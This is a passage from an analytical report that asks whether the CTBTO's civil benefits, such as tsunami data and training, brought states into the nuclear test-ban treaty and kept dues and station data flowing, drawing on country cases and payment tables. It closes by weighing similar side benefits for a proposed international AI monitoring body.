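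Open data would, however, make the network's benefits harder to use as a political argument. Under vDEC the CTBTO knows who its users are, asks them to credit it and can report their number to its members. Someone who downloads the same recordings from an American archive may not realise that they come from a test-ban network, and may live in a country that never signed the treaty. Gibbons nevertheless expects wider use to help keep the network going. That depends on whether users who never signed anything would speak up for it. The arrangement they rely on is also insecure, since any of the three governments could stop publishing its data at any time.

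## Did civil benefits bring states into the treaty? Thailand, Comoros and Cuba

Lassina Zerbo, who headed the CTBTO from 2013 to 2021, believed that the monitoring network's spin-off benefits helped persuade governments to sign and ratify the treaty. *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (2015) quotes Zerbo as saying that the organisation was trying to attract more developing countries. Monitoring for nuclear tests "is not their priority", he said, so the CTBTO had to see what else its technology could do for them. He told Inter Press Service that states had invested about a billion dollars in the network and that spin-offs gave an "immediate payback", and that this increased support for the treaty.

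Supporters of this view add that help with earthquakes and tsunamis offsets the cost of membership, and that training courses produce specialists who can tell ministers the treaty is worth joining. They conclude that nuclear strategy alone cannot explain which states join. As examples, they cite Thailand, which ratified in 2018, and Comoros and Cuba, which ratified about two weeks apart in February 2021.

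### What signing gives a state and what ratifying adds

Signing already gives a state the data, the training courses and the chance of a tsunami agreement, so ratifying adds only a firmer commitment to the ban. In many countries, ratifying also requires a vote in parliament and a new law. A government that wanted only the data would sign but not ratify. If the treaty entered into force, only states that had ratified would have a right to the data. But it cannot enter into force while nine Annex 2 ratifications are missing, so for now no government needs to ratify to protect its access.

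United Nations records of signatures and ratifications show that the offer of tsunami data can have influenced few states' decisions to join the treaty. By November 2006, when the members made the supply of data permanent, 177 of today's 188 signatories had already signed. The permanent offer can therefore have influenced at most eleven decisions to sign. Since then 43 states have ratified, but 33 of them had signed before the offer and could use the data whether they ratified or not.

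Cost does seem to have concerned some governments. When Colombia ratified in 2008 and Guatemala in 2012, both declared that they would owe no money under the treaty until it entered into force.

### Thailand, 2018

Thailand signed the treaty on 12 November 1996 and ratified it on 25 September 2018, almost 22 years later. By then it was already one of 15 countries with a tsunami agreement, according to CTBTO's *Thailand ratifies the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2018), so its warning centre gained nothing new from ratification.

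Thai officials had been interested in the data for years. In 2009, when Thailand chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Foreign Minister Kasit Piromya met the head of the CTBTO to discuss tsunami warning and ratification. They agreed to translate material on the treaty's benefits into Thai, according to a foreign ministry text on the Thai news site RYT9. Kasit promised to speed up ratification, which the government's legal advisers were then considering. CTBTO reports a similar promise at a regional workshop where tsunami data were a popular topic. Thailand took another nine years to ratify, so the data were probably not decisive.

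Legal work may explain much of the delay. In 2018 Thailand passed the *Protection of the Operation of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization Act* (Office of Atoms for Peace, 2018), which recognises the CTBTO as a legal person in the country. Such bills rarely affect elections, so they can wait in a ministry for a long time unless somebody pushes for them.

Thailand had one reason to ratify because of its neighbours, since the other nine ASEAN members had already done so, most recently Myanmar in 2016. Zerbo welcomed the ratification as a sign of support for disarmament and congratulated ASEAN on having all its members in the treaty. The CTBTO's announcement mentions the tsunami agreement, but not as a reason for ratifying.

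The diplomatic calendar probably affected the date. Lewis notes in *Nielsen on Thailand, Tuvalu and the Test Ban* that foreign ministers were due to meet at the United Nations two days later to call for the treaty's entry into force. Governments evidently like to have a ratification to announce around the time ministers gather in New York for the General Assembly. Ten of the 43 ratifications since November 2006 fell between 21 and 26 September, when fewer than one would be expected if ratifications were spread evenly through the year.

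Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) says that the country now uses the data for earthquake and tsunami warning and that its experts have benefited from the training. In June 2025 Thai officials encouraged visitors from Brunei to use the data too, according to CTBTO's *Activities Undertaken by Signatory and Ratifying States under Measure (L)* (2025). These benefits may well have kept Thai officials in touch with the CTBTO during the long wait, which would have made ratification easier once the law was ready, but that is a smaller role than persuading Thailand to ratify.

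### Comoros, February 2021

Comoros, a group of islands between Madagascar and Mozambique, signed in December 1996 and ratified on 19 February 2021. It appears to fit the incentive argument well. In 2017 the CTBTO invited Comorian experts to an EU-funded workshop in Namibia, where African scientists practised analysing seismic data. The country also has an active volcano, Karthala, which forced thousands of people from their homes in 2005. CTBTO's *Comoros becomes 170th state to ratify the CTBT* (2021) describes the monitoring data as particularly relevant for that reason.

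Comoros already had a National Data Centre, which Zerbo visited in 2018, so it did not need to ratify the treaty to monitor its volcano. Foreign Minister Dhoihir Dhoulkamal said the country ratified because it was committed to a world free from nuclear threats, to peace and to sustainable development. Of these reasons, only sustainable development is even loosely related to civil benefits.

Supporters of the treaty also campaigned for Comoros to ratify it. Zerbo went to the capital, Moroni, in December 2018, and members of parliament held a seminar on ratification. CTBTO's *Advancing CTBT Ratification in Comoros* quotes a prediction that this parliament would authorise ratification "after nearly two decades". The CTBTO also credits other parliaments, especially Madagascar's, and a campaign by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Francophonie, which brings together legislators from French-speaking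 countries. An ambassador of the wider Francophonie organisation said the Comorian president had kept a promise to the organisation.

Arms Control Today's *Two States Ratify the CTBT* (2021) reports that Comoros ratified a second agreement on the same day, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That treaty bans the weapons themselves and has no sensor network, so access to data cannot have been the reason for ratifying it. The president had signed it in 2017. In 2020 the foreign ministry and a local partner of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) held a workshop on the treaty for members of parliament, who later approved it.

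The simplest explanation for ratifying two nuclear treaties on the same day is that one reason applied to both, such as a general wish to support disarmament. Or the government may have found it convenient to send both documents to New York together. The training in Namibia could still have helped if the specialists who attended later advised parliament, but this would need evidence that they did.

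### Cuba, February 2021

Cuba is a better test than Thailand or Comoros because, before joining, it had not signed the treaty and had no right to the data. It signed and ratified on the same day, 4 February 2021, and its officials named civil benefits as a reason.

In October 2019 Cuba's science minister, Elba Rosa Pérez Montoya, told a workshop in Havana organised by her ministry and the CTBTO that Cuba could gain access to information and strengthen its earthquake warning system (CTBTO, *Executive Secretary inaugurates Science Diplomacy events in Cuba and in the Dominican*). After the ratification Cuba's ambassador in Vienna, Loipa Sánchez Lorenzo, said more explicitly that the chance to benefit from the CTBTO's technologies, data and training "contributed to Cuba's decision" (CTBTO, *Cuba joins the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2021).

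Both women also gave other reasons. Pérez Montoya called joining a sign of Cuba's "commitment to peace", and Sánchez Lorenzo spoke of disarmament and of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Cuban officials left out the civil benefits when they spoke to other audiences. OnCuba News' *Cuba firma Tratado de Prohibición Completa de Ensayos Nucleares* summarises the foreign ministry's announcement, which dealt with disarmament and the regional zone. Foreign Minister Rodríguez Parrilla announced the ratification to a disarmament forum right after praising the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which Cuba had been the fifth state to ratify. At a September 2021 conference on bringing the test-ban treaty into force, Cuba (2021) again gave disarmament as the only reason for its decision.

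Officials choose reasons to suit their listeners, so the ambassador's remark at a CTBTO ceremony may partly have been politeness to the host, and the disarmament speeches should be read with the same caution. Cuba's actions are better evidence of its motives. A state that wanted only the data could have signed and put off ratifying, as Thailand and Comoros did in 1996. Cuba ratified at once, which suggests that it wanted the commitment as well. Nearly all its neighbours had also joined. After Cuba joined, Dominica was the only one of the region's 33 countries that had not signed, according to InDepthNews' *Latin American and Caribbean Countries Support the Nuclear Test Ban*.

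Cuba concluded its tsunami agreement only on 16 September 2025, more than four and a half years after joining the treaty. This apparent lack of urgency is weak evidence against the ambassador's explanation, because Cuba was entitled to the data as soon as it signed the treaty. According to CTBTO (2025), Cuba also took part in a pilot project that supplied equipment for its National Data Centre, and Cuban experts regularly attend CTBTO courses.

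The data do less to explain why Cuba joined when it did. The CTBTO began supplying data to tsunami centres in 2005, and Cuba stayed out for another 16 years. Cuba became an observer at the CTBTO in 2015, and Zerbo visited in 2016, 2018 and 2019. The benefits probably gave diplomats on both sides something useful to discuss once the government was interested, but the evidence supports little more than saying that they contributed to Cuba's decision.

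Tonga, the newest member, had an even more obvious use for the network, because the volcano that raised waves across the Pacific in 2022 is Tongan. Yet when Tonga signed and ratified the treaty on 7 July 2026, the statements in CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) were about the harm that nuclear testing had done in the Pacific and about the South Pacific's nuclear-free zone. Norway and Panama had written to Tonga a year earlier to encourage it to join. They also wrote to Somalia, Bhutan, Nepal and South Sudan, but none of those four had signed or ratified in response by July 2026.

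### The countries that the 2004 tsunami hit

Supporters of the incentive argument chose Thailand, Comoros and Cuba as examples because they had joined. A fairer test is to take countries that had a strong reason to want the data and see what they did. The University of Washington's *12/26/2004 Sumatra FAQ* lists 18 countries and territories damaged by the 2004 tsunami, including the French island of Réunion. Nine of the states concerned had already ratified the treaty. The other nine acted as follows.

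| State | In December 2004 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | Signed | Ratified September 2005 |
| Malaysia | Signed | Ratified January 2008 |
| Indonesia | Signed | Ratified February 2012 |
| Myanmar | Signed | Ratified September 2016 |
| Thailand | Signed | Ratified September 2018 |
| Sri Lanka | Signed | Ratified July 2023 |
| Somalia | Not signed | Signed September 2023, not ratified |
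| India | Not signed | Still not signed |
| Mauritius | Not signed | Still not signed |

Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand suffered the most deaths. Indonesia took seven years to ratify, Thailand almost 14 and Sri Lanka more than 18, while India has never signed.

All six signatories that the tsunami hit eventually ratified, but many other states also ratified in the same period. On the day of the tsunami, 54 states had signed without ratifying, so we can use the United Nations' signature and ratification dates to compare the six with the other 48.

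| Signed but not ratified in December 2004 | Ratified by end of 2010 | By end of 2014 | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit by the tsunami (6 states) | 2 (33%) | 3 (50%) | 6 (100%) |
| All others (48 states) | 25 (52%) | 32 (67%) | 41 (85%) |

The six countries were slower to ratify than the rest for at least ten years, even though the rest include the United States, China, Iran, Israel and Egypt, which have their own reasons for not ratifying. Six countries are too few to prove that the tsunami data had no effect, but a strong effect should have shown up in the first decade, when memories of the disaster were fresh and the data were newly on offer.

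For the three states that had not signed, access to the data did depend on signing. India built a national warning centre and now helps to provide the regional service, so it needs the network less than it did in 2004. Its objections to the treaty were never about data. India refused to accept the treaty text in 1996, and the Geneva negotiations ended without the consensus they required. The United Nations General Assembly then adopted the treaty by a vote, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, and India voted against it.

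Mauritius has no nuclear weapons, but it still has not signed the treaty. One possible reason is that the treaty lists the monitoring network's hydrophone station at Diego Garcia, an island Mauritius claims, under the United Kingdom.

### Annex 2 states with full access

The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed the treaty in 1996 and have been entitled to its monitoring data ever since. The United States also has a tsunami warning agreement, but none of the five has ratified the treaty. The most recent Annex 2 state to ratify was Indonesia, in 2012, and Russia has since withdrawn its ratification.

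Declarations that some of these states made at or soon after signing help to explain why, since they raise issues that more seismic data would not settle. China said it had to keep its nuclear weapons safe, reliable and effective for as long as other states relied on theirs. Iran complained that the treaty bans explosions but not other ways of developing weapons, and it objected to sharing a regional group with Israel. Israel rejected that objection.

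In Inter Press Service's *Nuke Test Ban Treaty Still in Limbo, U.N. Complains* (2015), the disarmament campaigner John Hallam also gave a political explanation for the holdouts. He said that Republicans in the United States had made clear they would not ratify, and that China and one or two others had said they would follow once the United States had ratified. On his account, several states are waiting for an American decision that civil benefits have no obvious way of changing.

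### Slow influence through trained experts

Supporters can fairly reply to much of this that the benefits were never meant to be traded for ratification. They can argue that scientists who come to a course get to know the staff in Vienna and start to use the recordings. Years later, when a minister asks whether the treaty is worth a place on parliament's agenda, someone in the country knows what it does and wants parliament to consider it. Zerbo made this case to India in a newspaper column in February 2015, suggesting that scientific cooperation could lead India to take part in the exchange of data, as a first step towards "familiarity and trust".

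This version explains how civil benefits could encourage ratification in a state that already has the data. It also fits the long delays in Thailand and Comoros, but it would fit almost any delay. Ratification four years after a workshop can be credited to the training, and even twenty years without ratification would not show that the training had failed. Nine people from India and 12 from Pakistan had registered for the CTBTO's conference in June 2015, and a spokesperson hoped they would "carry the word back home", but neither country has signed the treaty in the eleven years since.

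The CTBTO was also encouraging researchers in such countries to find partners who could get them some of the data. That builds familiarity, but it gives their governments one less reason to sign.

The claim about slow influence could be tested, because the CTBTO presumably knows how many people it has trained from each country and when. If training helps, then among the 54 states that had signed but not ratified in 2004, those with more trained experts should have ratified sooner than similar states with fewer. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that the CTBTO invited people from countries that were already close to ratifying, as it may have done with Comoros.

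Training and outreach might be worth the money even if they have only a small effect on ratification. The CTBTO spent about $3 million of its $130 million budget on them in 2015, and members need trained people to use the data anyway. In a country like Comoros, a few specialists who know the treaty could plausibly lead the government to ratify it rather than neglect it. More training would probably matter less in the United States and China, which already have plenty of specialists.

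## Did civil benefits keep money and station data flowing?

After a state joins the treaty, it owes dues every year and must keep any stations it hosts transmitting every day. If civil benefits win the CTBTO lasting support, the members that enjoy them should be more willing than others to pay and to keep sending data, especially when the organisation is short of money, as it has been since 2025.

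### A frozen budget and a fall in payments

CTBTO puts its 2025 budget at $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. It budgets in two currencies to limit exchange-rate losses. At the notional rate it uses of one euro to the dollar, the total is $139.3 million. Members approved the same total for 2026. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, an unchanged budget buys about 3 per cent less after one year and 6 per cent less after two.

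Members also paid a smaller share of their dues. By the end of 2025 the organisation had collected 84.3 per cent of that year's dollar dues, compared with 95.4 per cent a year earlier, so the unpaid share had more than tripled. The collection rate for euro dues fell from 93.4 to 83.5 per cent. If members were billed for the whole budget, about $12.8 million and €9.5 million remained unpaid, or 16 per cent of the total.

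Of the 187 signatories, 104 had paid in full, 20 had paid in part and 63 had paid nothing. The organisation still collected 84 per cent of the money because rich states owe most of it and usually pay.

A $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023 softened the effect. Members gave up their claim to $12.4 million of it, putting $9.9 million of that into keeping the stations running and $2.3 million into training. This is better evidence of support than a speech, because governments gave up money they could have had back. It is little evidence of their motives, though, since a working seismometer serves test detection and tsunami warning equally.

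In its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026), the European Union said collection had improved slightly by May 2026, but it was worried about the growing backlog of postponed station work. A month later, the members had still not agreed on the 2027 budget. In its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026), the EU asked the secretariat to keep sharing its contingency plans and to explain how it would deal with the shortage.

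Even so, the share of data arriving from the stations stayed high in the first half of 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026). But a funding cut takes time to affect a sensor network, because old equipment keeps working for a while. CTBTO has kept major equipment in use past its planned life and concedes that it cannot do so indefinitely. In 2025 it was working on, or had finished, 62 projects to replace or rebuild equipment at its stations.

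### Do states with tsunami agreements pay more reliably?

Of the civil benefits, tsunami data give the best test, because CTBTO publishes both the names of the 22 states whose warning centres have agreements and lists of which states have paid. The table below is this reference's own count from CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025), which covers payments up to 31 December 2025, and *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), which covers them up to 23 August 2026. The table leaves out Tonga, which joined only in July 2026.

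| Dues and signatories | Paid in full | Paid in part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, with a tsunami agreement (22) | 15 (68%) | 2 (9%) | 5 (23%) |
| 2025, without one (165) | 89 (54%) | 18 (11%) | 58 (35%) |
| 2026 to August, with an agreement (22) | 14 (64%) | 3 (14%) | 5 (23%) |
| 2026 to August, without one (165) | 81 (49%) | 24 (15%) | 60 (36%) |

In both years, states with agreements were about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid in full than states without them. Seven states with agreements did not pay in full for 2025. Peru and the United States paid part, and Chile, Cuba, Honduras, Madagascar and Venezuela paid nothing. By August 2026, Peru had paid that year's bill in full. Indonesia, Madagascar and Russia had paid part, and Chile, Cuba, Honduras, the United States and Venezuela had paid nothing. Some of these governments may simply pay late in the year.

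Wealth could explain the whole gap. Half of the states with agreements belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich, compared with only 27 of the other 165. Rich states can pay more easily, and they are also more likely to have a warning centre able to use the data. Splitting the 2025 figures by OECD membership gives this:

| Paid 2025 dues in full | With a tsunami agreement | Without one |
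|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 9 of 11 (82%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |
| Other signatories | 6 of 11 (55%) | 64 of 138 (46%) |

Among OECD members, those with agreements paid slightly less reliably than those without. Among the rest, they paid slightly more reliably. Suppose that the 22 states with agreements had paid at the same rates as the other states in their own row. The number paying in full would then have been

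11 × 25/27 + 11 × 64/138 ≈ 10.2 + 5.1 = 15.3.

The actual number was 15. The same calculation for August 2026 predicts 14.3, and the actual number was 14. After this rough adjustment for wealth, there is no longer any sign that tsunami agreements are associated with better payment.

Cuba and Peru also signed their agreements too late to have affected the 2025 dues, in September and December of that year. Without them, 15 of 20 states with agreements had paid in full, compared with the 14.4 predicted by the method above. A difference of less than one country is not evidence of an effect, but with so few countries, the comparison could easily miss a real effect on two or three of them.

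Peru went from part payment to full payment in the year after it signed its agreement, as a supporter of civil benefits would hope. Cuba, which signed three months earlier, paid nothing for either year. Venezuela's agreement dates from February 2024, according to an older version of CTBTO's list of recipients, and Honduras signed in the 20 months before that. Neither had paid anything for 2025 or 2026.

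Chile is the hardest case for the argument. It is an OECD member with a long, exposed coast. CTBTO lists destructive tsunamis or large earthquakes there in 2010, 2014, 2015 and 2016, and Chile already had its agreement by June 2022. Yet it had paid nothing towards either year's dues by the dates of the two lists. One explanation may be that it risked only its vote, because a signatory in arrears keeps its right to the data.

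The regional pattern also suggests that whether a state pays depends on something other than the data. All five Southeast Asian states with tsunami agreements (Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Thailand) paid their 2025 dues in full. None of the five Latin American and Caribbean states with agreements did, although both groups face tsunami risk and have the same kind of agreement. Among the Southeast Asian states without agreements, Brunei, Cambodia, Singapore, Viet Nam and landlocked Laos also paid, and only Timor-Leste did not.

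The states in the earlier cases have mixed payment records. Argentina, which had the CTBTO's help in searching for the San Juan, paid in full for both years, while Chile, the obvious comparison, paid nothing. Lasting goodwill from the search could explain the difference, but two years of payments cannot show whether Argentina already paid reliably before 2017. Malaysia paid in full for both years even though the network never found MH370. Of the three countries that supporters cite as having joined for the benefits, Thailand paid for both years, and Comoros and Cuba paid for neither.

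Some governments pay their dues because they consider them a legal obligation. In January 2026 Canada paid its share, about 7.8 million Canadian dollars. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada's assessed contribution to CTBTO Vienna International Centre* (2026) describes the payment as a "legally binding obligation of membership" and "non-discretionary". An official who pays for that reason does not need to consider the value of tsunami data, or even of test detection. If most reliable payers think this way, civil benefits could matter only to governments that treat payment as optional.

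### The United States: paying for the sensors

The largest contributor has not always paid its dues. In May 2007 the United States lost its vote in the CTBTO because of unpaid dues, which had built up since 2002 to $38 million, or about 20 months' worth, according to The Washington Times (2007). It was then responsible for nearly a quarter of the organisation's budget of about $100 million. CTBTO officials feared that other countries would follow its example.

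Officials in Washington disagreed about whether this mattered. Most of the political appointees who dealt with the issue were unconcerned. They opposed the treaty because the country might need to test its weapons again, and they doubted that the monitoring could detect cheating. They also pointed out that the United States would keep receiving the data whether or not it paid.

Intelligence officials and some civil servants wanted the United States to pay its arrears to the CTBTO. The United States could not put its own instruments in Iran or China, but the CTBTO could, because both countries had signed the treaty. One official wanted American "eyes and ears" inside the organisation, which could not employ Americans while the arrears lasted. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty, argued that without the money the CTBTO could not finish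 stations in places such as Turkmenistan, on Iran's border. He also cited the station at Yellowknife in Canada, which had picked up radioactive traces of North Korea's test in October 2006.

All of these arguments for paying concern detection. The Washington Times quotes nobody arguing that the data helped with tsunami warnings, although the tsunami centre in Hawaii had by then been receiving IMS data for about two years, and the members had made the supply permanent only six months before. Officials may have made that argument elsewhere, and it would have been an easy one to put to a Congress that had little interest in the treaty. But the opponents' point about free data would have been a good answer, since the Hawaii centre also kept its access to the data when the dues went unpaid.

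The United States also chose which parts of the work to support. From 2002 the Bush administration withheld about $800,000 a year, the part of its dues meant for on-site inspections, because it doubted that inspections would be effective. In 2018 the United States adopted a policy of continuing to support the monitoring without seeking ratification, and some members of Congress have tried to restrict American funding to the IMS alone. Such a policy treats the network as a source of intelligence worth paying for even if the treaty never takes effect.

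One legal restriction on the money, Section 1279E of the defence authorisation act for 2018, was still in force in June 2026. That month Foster (2026), a congressman from Illinois, proposed repealing it in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. He proposed this in a single sentence and gave no reasons.

American conduct became more contradictory in 2025. On 30 October President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. In November a UN General Assembly committee voted on a resolution calling for the treaty to enter into force. The United States cast the only vote against, with 168 in favour and three abstentions, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). *Tried and tested*, a European Leadership Network paper by Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues (2025), interprets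 the vote as a sign that American policy is moving away from the rest of the world's support for the treaty.

The United States paid only part of its 2025 dues, and nothing towards 2026 by late August. It could account for most of the shortfall, but the published lists do not give amounts. If its share of the budget is still nearly a quarter, paying only a third of its bill would leave the CTBTO about 16 per cent short, which is roughly the whole shortfall. Another 82 states owed money, but most of them have small bills.

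Technical cooperation still continued. The CTBTO lists the United States among the states that made voluntary contributions in 2025. The American National Data Centre supplied a new program for analysts, which 25 other national centres helped to test. The CTBTO was also trying out a system, built on another American gift, for monitoring the condition of stations. It held a training session on auxiliary seismic stations that it runs with the US Geological Survey. Upgraded American stations on Guam and Wake Island returned to full service.

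The United States voted against the treaty and fell behind on its dues while helping to improve the network. This makes sense for a government whose main interest is detecting other countries' tests. The State Department has publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities at test sites since 2019, according to the Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Part of the American contribution also comes through scientific agencies, where geologists may value the recordings for their own work. Either reason could explain a gift of software.

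### Silent stations in Russia and China

Russia still paid dues after withdrawing its ratification of the treaty in 2023. According to Ajudeonu and colleagues, Russian officials said the withdrawal restored "strategic parity" with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. Russia remained a signatory, paid its 2025 dues in full and had paid part of its 2026 dues by August of that year.

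Russia also kept working with the CTBTO secretariat on its stations. In spring 2025 the CTBTO held a technical course at Dubna for the people who run Russia's seismic and infrasound stations. Projects to replace equipment were under way at Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino, and Russian experts worked in Vienna at their government's expense, according to CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025). The Russian government could find this work worthwhile even if it had no interest in tsunamis. The United States accuses Russia, among other states, of testing, and Russia makes similar accusations in return, so it has its own use for independent recordings.

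In August 2019, Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data after an explosion at Nyonoksa, in northern Russia. The timing is suspicious, but stations fail for many reasons, and the outage alone does not prove that anyone switched them off.

The episode shows a difficulty particular to monitoring accidents. After Fukushima, a country far from the plant benefited from every reading that showed low levels. But readings may embarrass the country where an accident happens, or reveal what it was working on, so it has the strongest reason to withhold the data when its neighbours most want them. The civil use of the network could therefore make sending data less attractive to that country.

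China has also interrupted transmissions from its stations, and the same caution applies to its motives. In 2025 it was cooperating with the CTBTO, which certified a Chinese infrasound station, sent teams to two radionuclide stations and was replacing equipment at the seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou. China also paid for a research fellowship at the organisation. Russia has a tsunami agreement and China does not, but both paid in full for 2025 and had paid in part for 2026 by August of that year.

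Most outages have mundane causes. In 2025 the secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for stations that could not operate as required or were about to fail, including some in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain, whose governments support the treaty and pay on time. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical help during the year. The number of stations not sending data is therefore a poor guide to which governments support the network. Comparing repair times across countries would be more useful, because a host government can speed up a repair by letting in engineers and clearing spare parts through customs, or quietly delay it. The CTBTO sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025 and still has to ask some of them to clear deliveries quickly and without taxes or duties.

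Missing stations can become a political argument too. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Israel has complained that neighbouring countries are slow to build their stations and that some existing ones do not provide data. Israel named reliable verification in the Middle East as one of its main considerations before ratifying. It pays its dues in full, and the service it asks for in return is nuclear test detection.

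### Gifts for plume models and Indonesian seismometers

Voluntary contributions are better evidence of motives than dues are, because a donor chooses what its money is for. The clearest link between a civil use and a payment is Japan's gift after the Fukushima accident. According to the CTBTO, Japan had given more than $730,000 by March 2012, within a year of the accident, to improve the organization's atmospheric transport modelling.

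Even so, the sum was small, about half of one per cent of the CTBTO's present annual budget, and its purpose was not purely civil. The model that predicts where a reactor's plume will go can also trace xenon back to a suspected test site, and Japan is close to North Korea. Japan has since helped pay for a project that measures normal levels of radioactive xenon, with mobile equipment at three places in Japan, so that analysts can recognise a leak from a nuclear test.

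Indonesia's seismic stations are a second example. Italy and the European Union paid for the work that got two of them transmitting again in 2025, although the treaty makes host countries pay for auxiliary stations. The recordings go to Vienna and to Indonesian institutions, and CTBTO says this strengthens the country's tsunami warning system. Indonesia has suffered so much from tsunamis that it would seem to have had a strong reason to fund the work itself. It may have had more urgent uses for the money, or it may have relied on its own much denser network. Either way, the stations' usefulness for tsunami warning did more to attract donors than to keep Indonesia paying.

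The EU links its funding to civil uses more openly than any other donor. The European Union's *EU Statement* to the UN General Assembly in 2026 called for "fully exploiting" the civil and scientific applications of the data, and then described its financial support. The EU has given more than €36 million since 2006, or about €1.8 million a year, a little over one per cent of the CTBTO's budget. Some of it paid for research access and some for equipment in countries that could not otherwise use the data. But the same statement put the treaty's "obvious contribution to international peace and security" first, and all 27 EU members pay their dues in full whether or not they have a tsunami agreement.

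Most of the other contributions that CTBTO describes for 2025 were for verification. NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation, gave software that checks how well the seismic stations can detect events. France lent a new xenon detector and gave a program that checks the quality of the data. Canada promised gamma-ray cameras for the practice inspection in Namibia, and South Korea helped with the inspection's transport costs. Better seismic data also helps civil users, but a donor who mainly wanted to help them would be unlikely to start with inspection equipment.

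Voluntary gifts could not make up for unpaid dues. The 2025 shortfall was about 30 times Japan's gift. Donors also tend to fund a particular station, course or machine, while the organisation has to pay staff and power bills everywhere.

### Defending the network since late 2025

The threats to resume testing forced the CTBTO's supporters to defend it, and they have mostly done so by talking about tests. In April 2026 Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, told reporters at the United Nations that one test would lead to others in a spiral that might never stop. According to the Associated Press, he said the network could detect even a relatively small nuclear weapons explosion anywhere in the world, and that if a state tested a weapon, "it will be known to all". He had recently made the case against testing to Russia's foreign minister in Moscow.

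Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made the same argument in August, warning that any resumption of nuclear testing would "erode decades of restraint" and could set off an arms race, Lederer reports for the Associated Press. The European Union had argued similarly at the conference on the treaty's entry into force, citing the data governments quickly received after North Korea's tests.

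In November 2025 the Philippine ambassador in Vienna, Evangelina Bernas, urged other members to fund the monitoring system. The Philippines had paid its own dues. According to *Philippines Calls on States to Uphold Moratorium on Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2025), she began with the norm against nuclear tests and the strain that world politics was putting on it, rather than with civil benefits. Her country had reason to stress those benefits, since it receives tsunami data, sits on one of the world's most active earthquake belts, and publicised IMS readings after Fukushima.

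Officials naturally talk about tests when someone threatens to carry one out, but civil benefits may still help an agency defend its budget when nobody is thinking about nuclear weapons. Alarm about testing has not brought in much money so far. The threats became public late in 2025, too late to affect most of that year's payments, but even by the following May the EU reported only a slight improvement in collection. By 23 August 2026, ten months after Trump's announcement, 95 states had paid that year's dues in full, and 65 of those that had been members since the start of the year had paid nothing.

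## Could an AI monitoring body win support through side benefits?

The CTBTO's members agreed on the treaty and the sensors first and found most of the civil uses later. A body to check compliance with an AI agreement exists only in proposals, so its designers could still choose what members would get besides verification.

### What the proposals offer

Most proposals for an AI monitoring body take the IAEA as their model. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and helps members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), academics, companies, states and leaders including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General proposed an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the IAEA and the Organisation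 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

The CTBTO comes up less often, mainly as a technical model. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares inspection rules in 33 arms control treaties and finds that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The paper proposes a "Global AI Monitoring Network" that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use, and measurements that operators volunteer. Inspectors would investigate anything unusual. The proposal does not address whether states would accept such a treaty, and it lists no benefits for members other than verification.

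*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the OPCW attract members by supporting peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry, and suggests that an AI agreement could do the same by sharing safe applications of AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a suggestion that groups of states build large computing centres for the Global South. It also describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a "Grand Bargain" on AI, in which the United States and China would negotiate a first version of an agency by 2028.

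Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely, because the spread of the technology is hard to control. Side benefits would not make that spread easier to control, but they might affect how many states are willing to try creating such a body.

### By-products and payments

An AI monitoring body could offer safe AI applications and computing centres to make joining attractive, but the body or its richer members would have to fund these separately. Monitoring itself would also produce by-products, such as figures on how much electricity data centres use. These can be very cheap to share, as the CTBTO's tsunami data are.

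Governments would have more reason to defend monitoring if they used its by-products than if the body gave them separate benefits. An energy ministry that relied on the body's electricity figures, for example, would lose them if monitoring stopped. A science ministry that received free computing time would not have this reason to defend monitoring, and might even prefer the body to buy more machines and hire fewer inspectors.

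Payments can be much larger than side benefits, and the body can withhold them from a government that breaks the rules. It could hardly withhold an urgent warning, and it could not withhold a published statistic.

### Five candidate by-products

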